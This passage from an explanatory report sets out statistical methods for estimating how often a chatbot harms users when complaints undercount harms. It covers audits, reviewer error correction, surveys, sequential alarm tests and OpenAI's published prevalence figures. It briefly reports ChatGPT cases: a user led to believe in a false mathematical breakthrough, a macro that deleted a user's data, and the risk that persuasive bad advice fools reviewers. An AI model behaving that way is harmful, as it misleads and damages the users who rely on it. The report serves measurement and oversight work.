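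Another option is to give a range. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) calculates which totals are compatible with limited knowledge about the dependence, and applies the method to people who inject drugs in Brussels. Suppose the chatbot company assumes only that ticket filers are one to five times as likely to contact the regulator as harmed users in general. The estimate becomes 500 to 2,500 harms, before allowing for chance. This range includes the true number, but its upper end comes entirely from the company's guess of five.

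Researchers can sometimes compare official reports with other records of the same harms. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) cites two such comparisons for road injuries. In France, linked records of 59,714 casualties gave a police reporting rate of 37.7%. In Hyderabad, 2.3% of non-fatal injuries treated in outpatient clinics were reported to the police.

Adding more lists will not reveal people who have no chance of appearing on any of them, such as those who do not know that a chatbot was involved.

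### Using outside knowledge of reporting

A Bayesian analyst can combine complaint counts with a prior distribution, which describes the values of r the analyst considers plausible before seeing the counts. Stoner and colleagues took this approach with tuberculosis cases in Brazil. The World Health Organization had estimated that the country detected 91% of cases in 2012, 84% in 2013 and 87% in 2014, each with considerable uncertainty.

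From these figures, Stoner and colleagues built a prior for the average reporting probability, r. They gave its log-odds, log[r/(1 − r)], a normal distribution with a mean of 2, which corresponds to 88%. The WHO's uncertainty implied a standard deviation of about 0.4, or a 95% range for r of 77% to 94%. They increased it to 0.6, which gives a range of 70% to 96%.

Stoner and colleagues chose the wider prior after running simulations. Each simulation used 100 artificial regions with known true counts and an average reporting probability of about 50%. They varied the centre and width of the prior, then checked how often the model's 95% prediction intervals contained the true counts. The intervals remained reliable unless the prior was both narrow and far from the truth. When the prior's standard deviation was 0.4, an error of about 0.5 in its centre was enough to make the intervals less reliable.

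In one simulation, the prior was centred on about 65%, and the estimate moved from there towards the true value. The data probably helped only because the simulated regions followed the same mathematical form as the model, which real reporting may not do. In another experiment, adding some fully reported counts reduced the error more than narrowing the prior did. Treating a cause of under-reporting as a cause of disease, and a cause of disease as a cause of under-reporting, gave worse estimates than leaving both variables out.

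By the model's estimate, tens of thousands of cases may have gone unreported in Brazil each year. Cases were about two thirds as likely to be reported in areas where few patients started treatment within a day as in areas where almost all did. The model's 95% intervals contained 99.6% of the recorded counts, but a good fit to recorded cases cannot confirm the number of unreported ones. The national total depends mainly on the WHO figures.

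The approach suits tuberculosis in Brazil because most cases there are recorded. For the chatbot, the next table uses a prior of the same width, centred on the true reporting probability of 5%.

| | Centre of the prior | 95% range for r | Total implied by 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis in Brazil | 88% | 70% to 96% | 104 to 144 |
| Invented chatbot | 5% | 1.6% to 14.6% | 690 to 6,300 |

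The same uncertainty changes the Brazilian total by less than half but the chatbot's total ninefold. More weeks of complaints would not narrow the range. The company would also need a reason to centre its prior on 5%. If it used the median reporting probability for drug reactions, about 6%, and the true probability was 1%, the estimated harm rate would be about six times too low.

### Learning from complaints and unlabelled cases

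Positive-unlabelled learning is a family of methods for data in which some positive cases have labels and all other cases have none. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) gives harmful content on social networks and the side effects of medicines as examples.

Many of these methods assume that the labelled cases are a random sample of all positive ones. For the chatbot, this means that every harmed user is equally likely to complain, whatever the conversation was about. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, show how this assumption can yield r:

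1. Train a classifier to predict complaints, counting every conversation without one as negative. If it is accurate, its prediction for a conversation with features x is g(x) = r · P(harm | x).
2. Set aside some conversations that drew complaints and did not take part in the training.
3. Average g(x) over those conversations. If their features make it certain that they were harmful, P(harm | x) is 1 for each of them, and the average is r.
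4. Divide every prediction by r to get the probability of harm.

In one test, Elkan and Noto created 500 positive and 1,000 negative points and labelled 20% of the positives. Using only 20 labelled points for the averaging step, they estimated the labelling probability at 0.1928, close to the true value of 0.2.

The certainty required in step 3 is a second assumption, and it fails when the features are uninformative. Suppose every harmed chatbot user has the same 5% chance of complaining, but the classifier's only feature is whether a conversation concerns money. It then predicts a 0.2% chance of a complaint for every money conversation. All 100 complaints come from this group, so the averaging step gives an r of 0.2%. Dividing 100 complaints by 0.2% gives an estimate of 50,000 harms, equal to the total number of money conversations that week.

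*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys less demanding conditions. One is that the analyst can identify a group of cases that are all positive, called an anchor set. Suppose 40 users a week return to the chat and write that they lost money by following its advice. If 2 of them also complain, the estimated r is 5%. But users who take the trouble to write this may be unusually willing to complain. If 8 of the 40 complained, the estimate would be 20%, and the company would again conclude there were 500 harms.

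### Why complaints are not a random sample of harms

Even perfect features do not help if some harmed users are likelier to complain than others. Suppose the classifier could recognise every harmful conversation with certainty. It would predict a complaint in 17% of the harmful payment conversations and 1% of the harmful pension conversations. Averaging over the 100 complaints gives

(85 × 17% + 15 × 1%) / 100 = 14.6%,

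when the true average is 5%. The estimated total is 100 / 14.6%, or 685 harms. The two lists gave the same figure when reporting differed by topic, and for the same reason. Both methods measure how willing people are to report among those who did report, and that group contains too many willing reporters. In general, the averaging step gives the mean of r² divided by the mean of r, which exceeds the true mean whenever r varies.

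*When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026), which applies positive-unlabelled learning to outcomes that arrive late, calls the random-sample assumption both the most widely used and the most restrictive. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) gives an example of the assumption failing in customer data, where highly active users are more likely to receive a label.

Teisseyre and colleagues developed a test of the assumption. It ranks the unlabelled cases by how closely they resemble the labelled ones, and adds the top cases to the labelled set until the set is as large as the expected number of positives. It then repeatedly labels random cases in this set and checks whether the real labelled cases differ more from the set than the randomly labelled ones do. In experiments, the test detected several kinds of biased labelling.

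But the test needs the share of positive cases as an input, and for the chatbot company that share is the harm rate it is trying to find. The ranking is also a problem, because if the features showed only the topic, the test would fill its set of supposed harms almost entirely with payment conversations.

Other methods let r depend on the features, but they need further assumptions to separate r(x) from P(harm | x). Teisseyre and colleagues consider the problem unsolvable if reporting also depends on something the company does not record, such as embarrassment.

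### Comparing groups when the total is unknown

A company may still be able to learn which users suffer more harm. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, estimate the ratio between two groups' rates without estimating either rate. Their method assumes that there are no false reports, that everyone with the condition in a given group is equally likely to receive a label, and that the same features imply the same risk in both groups. The probability of a complaint from group g is then

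P(complaint | x, g) = P(harm | x) · r(g).

Suppose one group of chatbot users complains four times as often as another about every topic. Under these assumptions, the risk within a topic is the same for both groups, so the whole difference must come from the reporting probability, r(g). If both groups ask about the same mix of topics, they suffer harm at the same rate. If the second group asks more often about risky topics, its estimated harm rate is higher, but the overall level of harm remains unknown.

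Shanmugam and Pierson tested the method on simulated conditions in real hospital records, where it estimated the ratios more consistently than earlier methods. They also applied it to intimate partner violence, for which doctors diagnose only about a quarter of true cases. The method's estimates were higher for unmarried patients and for patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes, in line with earlier research.

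The assumption of equal risk is doubtful for chatbots. If a chatbot gave worse pension advice in Spanish than in English, and the features recorded the topic but not the quality of the answer, the extra harm to Spanish speakers would look like a greater willingness to complain. Shanmugam and Pierson suggest comparing their model with one that lets the effect of each feature differ between groups. If the second model fit better, that would suggest the assumption is wrong. But if the Spanish answers were worse by the same factor on every topic, both models would fit equally well, and the comparison would not reveal the problem.

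## Using audits to measure the harm rate directly

With complaints, users decide which conversations get a label. In an audit the company decides, so it knows each conversation's chance of selection. In a simple random sample, that chance is the same for harmful and harmless conversations, and for users who complain and users who never would. It follows that

P(harm | selected) = P(harm) = h,

so the share of harmful conversations in the sample estimates the harm rate itself, and the company doesn't need to know r.

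An audit can measure the harm rate directly only if the company can select any conversation. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI models to look for faults in past ChatGPT conversations. The models read only the conversations of users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its products. A random sample of those conversations would estimate the harm rate for those users, who may differ from people who opted out. Deleted conversations would also be missing from the sample and may differ from the rest, so a company should draw its sample early.

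### What a random sample costs

We assume for now that reviewers make no mistakes and that every harm is visible in the transcript. At the invented chatbot's harm rate of 0.2%, reviewers read an average of 500 conversations to find one harm. The table is based on a review time of five minutes per conversation.

| Conversations reviewed | Harms found on average | 95% interval for the harm rate | Reviewing time |
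|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.05% to 0.51% | 167 hours |
| 20,000 | 40 | 0.14% to 0.27% | 1,667 hours |
| 200,000 | 400 | 0.18% to 0.22% | 16,667 hours |

The standard error of the estimate is √(h(1 − h)/n), where h is the harm rate and n is the number of conversations reviewed. If the harm rate is 0.2%, an audit of 2,000 conversations has a standard error of 0.10 percentage points, or half the rate. The relative error depends almost entirely on the number of harms found, so measuring a rate ten times lower with the same relative error requires an audit ten times larger.

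Small audits can be falsely reassuring. If 0.2% of conversations are harmful, a company that reviews 500 of them has a 37% chance of finding no harm. If it finds none, it can say with 95% confidence only that the harm rate is below about 0.6% (three divided by the number of conversations reviewed).

If the company counts harmed users instead of harmful conversations, as suits a case like Brooks's, it should sample users and read all their conversations. If it sampled conversations and then looked up their users, it would pick someone with twenty conversations about twenty times as often as someone with one.

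### Reviewing risky conversations more often

A classifier can reduce the cost of an audit by flagging the conversations most likely to contain harm. Suppose a classifier trained on earlier complaints and audits flags 1% of the chatbot's conversations, and these contain 70% of the harms. The company reviews 400 flagged conversations and 1,600 unflagged ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
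| Conversations | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Harms | 1,400 | 600 |
| Conversations reviewed | 400 | 1,600 |
| Chance of selection | 4% | 0.16% |
| Harms found on average | 56 | 0.97 |
| Conversations that each reviewed one represents | 25 | 619 |

Reviewers would find about 57 harms in 2,000 conversations. Dividing one number by the other gives 2.85%, or 14 times the true rate, because the sample contains far too many flagged conversations. Inverse weights correct for this, as they did in Prati and de Faria's simulations. If π is a conversation's chance of selection, then

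estimated harm rate = (1/N) · Σ y/π.

Here N is the number of conversations in the cohort, and y is 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for a harmless one. The sum covers only the reviewed conversations. On average it comes to 56 × 25 plus 0.97 × 619, which is about 2,000 harms, or a harm rate of 0.2%.

The standard error falls from 0.10% to 0.063%, about what a random sample of 5,000 conversations would give. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still correct on average as long as every conversation has some chance of selection. If the company reviewed only flagged conversations, it would miss 600 harms and have no way of knowing that it had missed them.

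Over 90% of the remaining variance comes from the unflagged conversations, where each harm reviewers find adds 619 to the estimated total. In 38% of such audits, reviewers would find no harm among the 1,600 unflagged conversations, and the estimate would be about 0.14%. Finding one harm would raise the estimate to about 0.20%, and finding two would raise it to 0.26%. With so few possible outcomes, the usual interval of two standard errors on either side is unreliable.

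Changing the split between the two groups hardly reduces the standard error. The best split, about 250 flagged and 1,750 unflagged conversations, gives 0.062%. Improving the classifier helps much more. If the flagged 1% contained 95% of the harms, the original split would give a standard error of 0.032%, as good as a random audit of 20,000 conversations.

Weak warning signs do little to make the estimate more precise. Sheahan reports that ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models. If a tenth of the invented chatbot's conversations had twice the harm rate of the rest, reviewing a larger share of them would cut the standard error by less than 1%. Worsening mood is more useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody had thought to look for, which was Sheahan's aim.

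### Correcting a model's average

A classifier scores every conversation, including the 998,000 that nobody reviews. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses all these scores without assuming they are right. For a random audit, the estimate is

(average score over all conversations) + (average of y − score over the audited ones).

The second term measures the error in the scores and removes it. Suppose the company scores each flagged conversation 1 and every other conversation 0. The average score over all conversations is 1%, which is five times the true rate. In a random sample of 2,000 conversations, reviewers find 5 harms (0.25%), and the classifier has flagged 26 (1.3%). The correction is 0.25% − 1.3% = −1.05%, so the estimate is 1% − 1.05% = −0.05%.

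A negative harm rate is impossible, but the method is still correct on average. The problem is that most flagged conversations are harmless, so the scores add more noise than information. The standard error is 0.21%, twice that of the audit alone. *PPI++* (2023) points out this weakness and fixes it by choosing how much to rely on the predictions. In the form given by *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the estimate is

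(harm rate in the audit) + λ · (average score over all conversations − average score in the audit).

Setting λ = 0 uses the audit alone, and setting λ = 1 gives the original method. The best value here is about 0.14, because 14% of flagged conversations are harmful. The estimate becomes 0.25% + 0.14 × (1% − 1.3%), or 0.21%. This is lower than the audit's 0.25% because the sample happened to contain too many flagged conversations.

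Even with the best λ, the standard error falls only from 0.10% to 0.095%, because the flag explains only about a tenth of the variation between conversations. Using the same classifier to choose which conversations to review reduced the standard error to 0.063%. When harms are rare, a classifier is therefore more useful for choosing what to review than for adjusting the estimate afterward. A company can use it for both by dividing each audited difference, y − score, by that conversation's chance of selection. This improves on the weights alone if the scores also distinguish between conversations within the flagged and unflagged groups.

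The company shouldn't train the classifier on the same audited conversations used for the correction, because its scores would look too accurate on them and the correction would be wrong. Setting some labels aside for training avoids this but wastes labels when an audit finds only 40 harms. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) instead divides the labelled cases into parts and, for each part, trains a separate model on all the other parts. Every label then contributes to both training and correction, but no model scores a case it was trained on. In the paper's comparisons, this gave consistently more precise results than setting labels aside.

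### Reviewers who make mistakes

Reviewers make mistakes too, and at low harm rates even rare mistakes can dominate the result. Suppose they recognise 90% of harmful conversations, which is their sensitivity, and wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless ones as harmful. The share they mark is

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.005 × 99.8% = 0.68%,

more than three times the true rate. A larger sample would only measure the 0.68% more precisely.

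If the company knows both error rates, it can solve for the harm rate. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction:

h = (share marked harmful − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Here it gives (0.679% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) = 0.2%. A formula of the same form turns a complaint rate into a harm rate, treating complaints like a reviewer who notices only 5% of harms. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for complaints, which is one reason to prefer even imperfect reviewers.

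The corrected harm rate depends heavily on the reviewers' false-positive rate. Suppose the company tests its reviewers on 1,000 conversations known to be harmless, and they mark 5 as harmful. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate is then 0.16% to 1.16%. At the lower end, the corrected harm rate is 0.58%, and at the upper end it is below zero. To make this error as small as the sampling error in an audit of 20,000 conversations, the company would need to test the reviewers on about 60,000 harmless ones.

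A second, more careful review of the positives is far cheaper. In an audit of 20,000 conversations, the first reviewers would mark about 136 as harmful, but 100 of those would be harmless. If experts correctly removed those 100, dividing the remaining 36 by the 90% sensitivity would give an estimate of 40 harmful conversations. The company still has to estimate how many harms the first reviewers miss, for example by mixing known harmful conversations into their work, but an error in that estimate matters less. If the true sensitivity were 80%, reviewers would find 32 harms, and the company would estimate a rate of 0.18% instead of 0.2%.

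The correction works the same way when a language model does the reviewing. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for that case, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds an interval that allows for uncertainty in both error rates. The 2025 paper also proposes a way to decide how many harmful and harmless conversations to use when measuring those rates. For rare harms, most of the conversations should be harmless.

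*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured the error rates of one such judge, GPT-5.4, which decided whether two comments by different peer reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. This false-positive rate of 3.2% was tolerable for that task, but it is 16 times the invented chatbot's harm rate. With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%.

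As the study states, its correction assumes the same error rates across all 65,704 pairs it was applied to. A chatbot company would make a similar assumption if it measured its reviewers' error rates once and reused them for later model versions. If a new version gave bad advice more persuasively, both users and reviewers might believe it, and the reviewers' sensitivity would fall without anyone noticing.

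### Harms that the transcript does not show

Some harms never appear in the conversation. Sheahan describes a user who asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and the macro deleted entire rows. The AI judge recognised the fault only because the user ran the code, lost the data and came back to say so. If half of the invented chatbot's 2,000 weekly harms never appeared in a transcript, a perfect review of every transcript would give a harm rate of 0.1%, half the true rate.

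To find these harms, the company has to choose users at random and ask them what happened, after enough time has passed for the harm to appear. Drug companies do this with patients. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) describes two programmes in Peru that followed up users of prescribed eye drops by phone after 5, 30 and 60 days. The 246 glaucoma patients reported 94 reactions, and the 212 users of artificial tears reported 35. Per dose, this was thousands of times the rate of spontaneous reports to the manufacturer.

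That comparison exaggerates the under-reporting of serious harm, because all 129 reactions found by phone were mild, mostly irritation or burning. The spontaneous reports about the same two products included 21 moderate reactions and 2 severe ones. Asking everyone reveals many minor problems, but a sample of a few hundred people is too small to measure rare, severe ones. At the chatbot's harm rate, following up 246 conversations would find an average of 0.5 harms.

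Many users will not answer, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose the company contacts the users from 20,000 randomly chosen conversations, 40 of those users were harmed, and 30% of the unharmed users respond.

| Response rate among harmed users | Harms reported | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 | 0.10% |
| 30% | 12 | 0.20% |
| 60% | 24 | 0.40% |

Harmed users might respond more often because they have something to say, or less often because they are ashamed or angry, or have died. The survey is therefore also subject to reporting bias, though a milder form, since far more people answer a direct question than file a complaint. Without any assumption about the users who didn't respond, the middle row shows only that the harm rate is between 0.06%, if none of them were harmed, and 70%, if all of them were.

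The company can weight the answers so that the respondents match the full sample in topic, age and amount of use. This works only if, within each group, harm does not affect who answers. A better but more expensive check is to choose a random tenth of the 14,000 users who did not respond and try much harder to reach them, by phone or with a payment. Each answer from this group counts ten times. The 1,400 people would include about three harmed users, so the check could reveal only a large difference in harm rate from the first respondents.

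When and how the company asks also matters. If someone had called Brooks on 20 May 2025, he would probably have described a mathematical breakthrough. Asking about events, such as whether the user missed a payment or lost money, is safer than asking whether the chatbot did harm, because users can answer without having linked the event to the chatbot. A reviewer can then compare the answer with the transcript. But some of these users would have lost money anyway, so the company may need to compare them with similar people who did not receive the advice.

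### Using an audit to interpret complaints

An audit also makes the complaints more useful. Once the company has an estimate of h, it can divide the eventual complaint rate by it to get the reporting probability:

r = 0.01% / 0.2% = 5%.

The larger random audit's interval for the harm rate, 0.14% to 0.27%, implies an interval of about 3.7% to 7% for r. Allowing for chance variation in the 100 complaints widens this to about 3.5% to 7.2%. The audit of 2,000 gives 2% to 18%, the same range as the middle half of the drug-safety studies, so it adds little to what the company could have guessed.

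Dividing the two rates is much more precise than checking how many of the audited harms led to a complaint, because it uses all 100 complaints. With the direct check, 2 of the 40 audited harms would have led to a complaint on average, which gives a 95% interval of 0.6% to 17%.

False reports would make this estimate of r too high. If each cohort also drew 100 mistaken complaints, the estimate would be 10%, so the company should count only confirmed complaints. It should also apply the same definition of harm to complaints and audits. If the audit counts bad answers while the complaints concern lost money, their ratio is not a reporting probability. When the company surveys users, it should exclude their later complaints from the calculation, because the survey may have prompted them.

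As long as r stays the same, the company can estimate harm from complaints alone. If a later cohort eventually draws 130 complaints, dividing by 5% gives 2,600 harms, or 0.26% of conversations. The uncertainty in r alone gives a range of about 1,900 to 3,500. The company can also estimate harm before all the complaints arrive, by dividing the count so far by both r and the share of complaints expected by then. If 10% arrive in the first week, ten complaints that week imply 10 / (0.1 × 0.05), or 2,000 harms, five weeks before the count is complete.

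These estimates go wrong as soon as r changes. If r rose to 8%, the company would estimate 3,200 harms when there were still only 2,000. A new audit would correct this, but comparing two audits of 20,000 conversations each can reveal only large changes in r. With about 40 harms in each audit, the estimate of r would have to rise roughly 1.7-fold before chance became an unlikely explanation.

I would therefore treat a company's estimate of r as temporary and plan to replace it after any change to the model or the complaint form. One practical way to do this is to audit 2,500 random conversations every week, which adds up to 20,000 over eight weeks and provides results continuously. If the model or form changes during that period, the analyst can separate the reviews from before and after the change, though the intervals will be wider.

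A change in the mix of topics also shifts the average r. Users report payment harms more often than pension harms. If payment harms doubled from 500 to 1,000 a week, complaints would rise from 100 to 185. Dividing by 5% would give 3,700 harms, when the true total would be 2,500. Using a separate r for each topic would avoid this error, but an audit that finds 40 harms would on average find only 10 about payments, too few to estimate r for payments precisely.

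### OpenAI's prevalence figures

OpenAI has published some of the few figures that come from searching conversations rather than from complaints. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), released on 27 October, gives these initial estimates:

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
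| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The figures do not depend on anyone complaining, which is a large improvement on incident counts. But the first two describe the user's state, not ChatGPT's effect on it. Some of these people would have been in crisis without ChatGPT, and some probably received good advice from it. These figures are closer to estimates of exposure than of harm, and Mengesha and colleagues used the 0.15% for suicidal planning as an exposure estimate. The rows also overlap, because one person can show several signs. In the second row, the share of messages includes implicit signs, while the share of users includes only explicit ones.

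OpenAI says these were its best estimates at the time and warns that they may change substantially as its definitions and methods develop, so later figures may not be comparable. It adds that detecting a useful share of rare cases means accepting some false alarms, and that small differences in measurement can change the result a lot. But it does not give the sample size, an uncertainty interval or the error rates of its detection system.

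Those error rates could change the estimate substantially. If the system flagged 90% of the relevant users and nobody else, a measured 0.07% would correspond to a true share of 0.078%. If it also wrongly flagged 5 in every 10,000 other users, the true share would be 0.022%. OpenAI may already have corrected for this, but nobody outside the company can check from the published figures.

In the same post, OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of responses below its standards in recent traffic by 65% for psychosis or mania, 65% for self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. The post does not give the rates before or after the update, so a 65% reduction could be from 50% to 17.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. It does give rates for its tests. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm, for example, automated grading found 91% of responses acceptable after the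 update, compared with 77% before. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and notes that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

Clinicians who rated more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations agreed with each other in 71% to 77% of cases. If experts disagree that often about which responses are undesirable, it is unclear whose judgment a company should treat as correct when it measures its reviewers' error rates. Two careful audits could give different harm rates because different clinicians set the standard.

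Platformer, a technology newsletter, welcomed the figures and hoped OpenAI would update them within six months or a year to show whether the harms had become less common. The numbers OpenAI has published since then mostly measure other things. In one post, it reported that safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These tests measured responses, so they can't show how often such conversations occur or what happened to the users afterwards.

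OpenAI reported over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026 but gave no baseline for that number (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The number of referrals depends on how many threats the company detects and how serious a threat must be before it reports it to police, so a rise could come from better detection, a lower threshold or more danger. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The most useful details it could include for estimating a harm rate would be the number of conversations reviewed, how they were chosen, and the reviewers' error rates.

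### Who reads the conversations

Companies have not always looked for the harms they need to count. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, while some users were losing touch with reality, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. As a result, the company did not see how common conversations involving self-harm or distress were.

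Reviewing has since expanded, but mainly to handle individual cases. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others go to "a small team", which can ban accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. Because a detection system selects the conversations such a team sees, the team's findings could contribute to a harm rate only if the company also reviewed a random sample of the rest.

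Finding enough people to read conversations is probably not the main obstacle to an audit. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to show that people read real ChatGPT prompts to help improve OpenAI's models. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) puts the reported number of readers in the hundreds. At five minutes per conversation, 200 contractors could review a sample of 20,000 in about one working day. Judging signs of psychosis would take longer and require clinicians, but they would need to read only the conversations the first reviewers had marked, plus a sample of the rest to check for missed cases.

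Privacy is a more serious objection. The prompts that Cox saw could include sensitive personal information, and a random audit mostly exposes people who came to no harm. In an audit of 20,000 conversations with a harm rate of 0.2%, reviewers would read 19,960 harmless conversations to find 40 harmful ones. If a language model read the conversations first, people would see fewer of them. But at the 3.2% false-positive rate of the GPT-5.4 judge, about 640 harmless conversations would still go to a human reviewer.

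## Raising an alarm while reports are still arriving

An audit can measure the harm rate, but drawing and reading the sample takes time. Complaints keep arriving in the meantime, and a company can use them to raise an alarm (a finding that something has probably gone wrong) before it knows the harm rate.

Vaccine safety monitors use incomplete reports to raise alarms. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of illness after vaccination. According to an official description of the database, nobody can calculate an incidence rate from these reports, because many events go unreported and the exact number of doses given is unknown. Their purpose is to produce "signal flags". CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* defines a signal as a pattern or an unusually high number of reports, which scientists may then study to find out whether it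 reflects a real risk.

You can raise an alarm with less information than you need to estimate a rate. As long as people's reporting habits stay the same, complaints can show that harm has risen even if you don't know its level.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

An ordinary statistical test raises an alarm when data at least as extreme as those observed would occur less than 5% of the time if nothing were wrong. This limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% only if the company tests once, on an amount of data fixed in advance. A company that monitors complaints tests every week, and each test can raise a false alarm. If it tested each week's complaints separately for a year and nothing was wrong, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm.

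Testing all the data so far is less risky, because successive tests share most of their data, but false alarms still accumulate. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated 200 tosses of a fair coin and tested for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. At least one of the five tests found a bias in 16.5% of runs. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey in which people chose at random between imaginary political candidates. Testing after every tenth respondent, from the 100th to the 2,500th, found a non-existent preference in about 35% of simulations. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that with unlimited data, a false alarm becomes practically certain in most typical situations.

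One solution is to divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among the planned looks. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* describes how vaccine researchers do this, setting each look's share according to how much of the expected information has arrived. Another solution is an anytime-valid test, which keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5% across all looks, however many there are. In the coin simulation, such a test raised a false alarm in 3.1% of runs.

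However, anytime-valid methods take longer to detect weak effects. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* also reanalysed a real survey of 18,021 Europeans about asylum seekers. Ordinary 95% intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, while anytime-valid intervals did so for 20.

### Testing a group's share of the reports

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu, Raji and Recht apply anytime-valid tests to incident reports. They test whether a group sends more than β times its proportionate share of the reports, where the analyst chooses β. Suppose users over 65 have 20% of the invented chatbot's conversations. With β = 1.5, the test looks for evidence that they send more than 30% of the complaints.

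One version of the test works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the group's share is no higher than this limit. If s is the group's share of use, the procedure is:

1. Start with a wealth of 1 for each group.
2. Before each report arrives, choose a stake λ between 0 and 1, using only earlier reports.
3. If the report comes from the group, multiply its wealth by 1 + λ(1 − βs). Otherwise, multiply it by 1 − λβs.
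4. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches the number of groups divided by α, the accepted chance of any false alarm.

With λ = 0.5, a complaint from someone over 65 multiplies the wealth by 1.35, and any other complaint multiplies it by 0.85. If people over 65 send exactly 30% of complaints, the average factor is 0.3 × 1.35 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 1, so the bet is fair. If they send less, the wealth shrinks on average. In either case, a player who starts with 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This result, called Ville's inequality, lets the company check the wealth after every complaint.

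If people over 65 send half of all complaints, the test's wealth for that group roughly doubles with every ten complaints. With α = 5% and one group to test, it reaches the threshold of 20 after about 44 complaints. If the company tests ten groups, the threshold rises to 200, which takes about 77 complaints to reach. The full method does better than a fixed stake because it adjusts λ as evidence accumulates.

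The other version, a sequential Z-test, counts the group's reports and raises an alarm when the count exceeds the limit by a margin that allows for repeated checks. For a single group with a 30% limit, an alarm after 100 complaints requires 50 from that group, while an ordinary test with one check would require about 38. A quicker form of the Z-test uses a narrower margin, but its guarantee is approximate and needs many reports.

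### From excess reports to relative risk

A group can send too many reports because it suffers more harm or because it reports more readily. Dai, Gradu, Raji and Recht separate the two by dividing a group's reports, true and false, by its harms. It follows that

(share of reports) / (share of use) = (relative risk) × (group's reports per harm) / (average reports per harm).

Relative risk is the group's harm rate divided by the average rate. If the left side is at least β, and the group sends at most b times as many reports per harm as average, its relative risk is at least β/b. For example, a group flagged at β = 1.75 with b = 1.25 has a relative risk of at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so it suffers harm at least 40% more often than average.

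A company cannot estimate b from the reports. In the earlier example, two equal-sized groups of chatbot users have the same harm rate, but one reports 8% of harms and the other 2%. The first group sends 80% of the complaints, or 1.6 times its share of users, so a test with β = 1.5 would eventually flag it. The true b is 1.6, but a company that assumed b = 1.25 would conclude that this group's risk was at least 1.2 times the average, when it is exactly average.

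The test can also miss the topic that causes the most harm. If the company tested only conversations about money, pensions would make up half of the conversations but only 15% of the complaints. The test would never raise an alarm about pensions, however much data the company collected, even though conversations about them cause three quarters of the harm.

A second result gives a harm rate, but it needs stronger assumptions. Let T be the chance that a harmed member of the group reports, and F the chance that an unharmed member does, both divided by the average reporting rate of all users. The group's harm rate is then at least

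(β − F) / (T − F).

In the paper's example, β = 1.5, F = 1 and T = 2, which gives a harm rate of at least 50%. T is much larger for rare harms. If harmed chatbot users complain 5% of the time and the average across all users is 0.01%, T is the ratio of the two, or 500. With no false reports, a flag at β = 1.5 would then imply a harm rate of at least 0.3%. But a company that knows T is 500 already knows the reporting probability, which it could not learn from the complaints.

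### Myocarditis after Covid-19 vaccination

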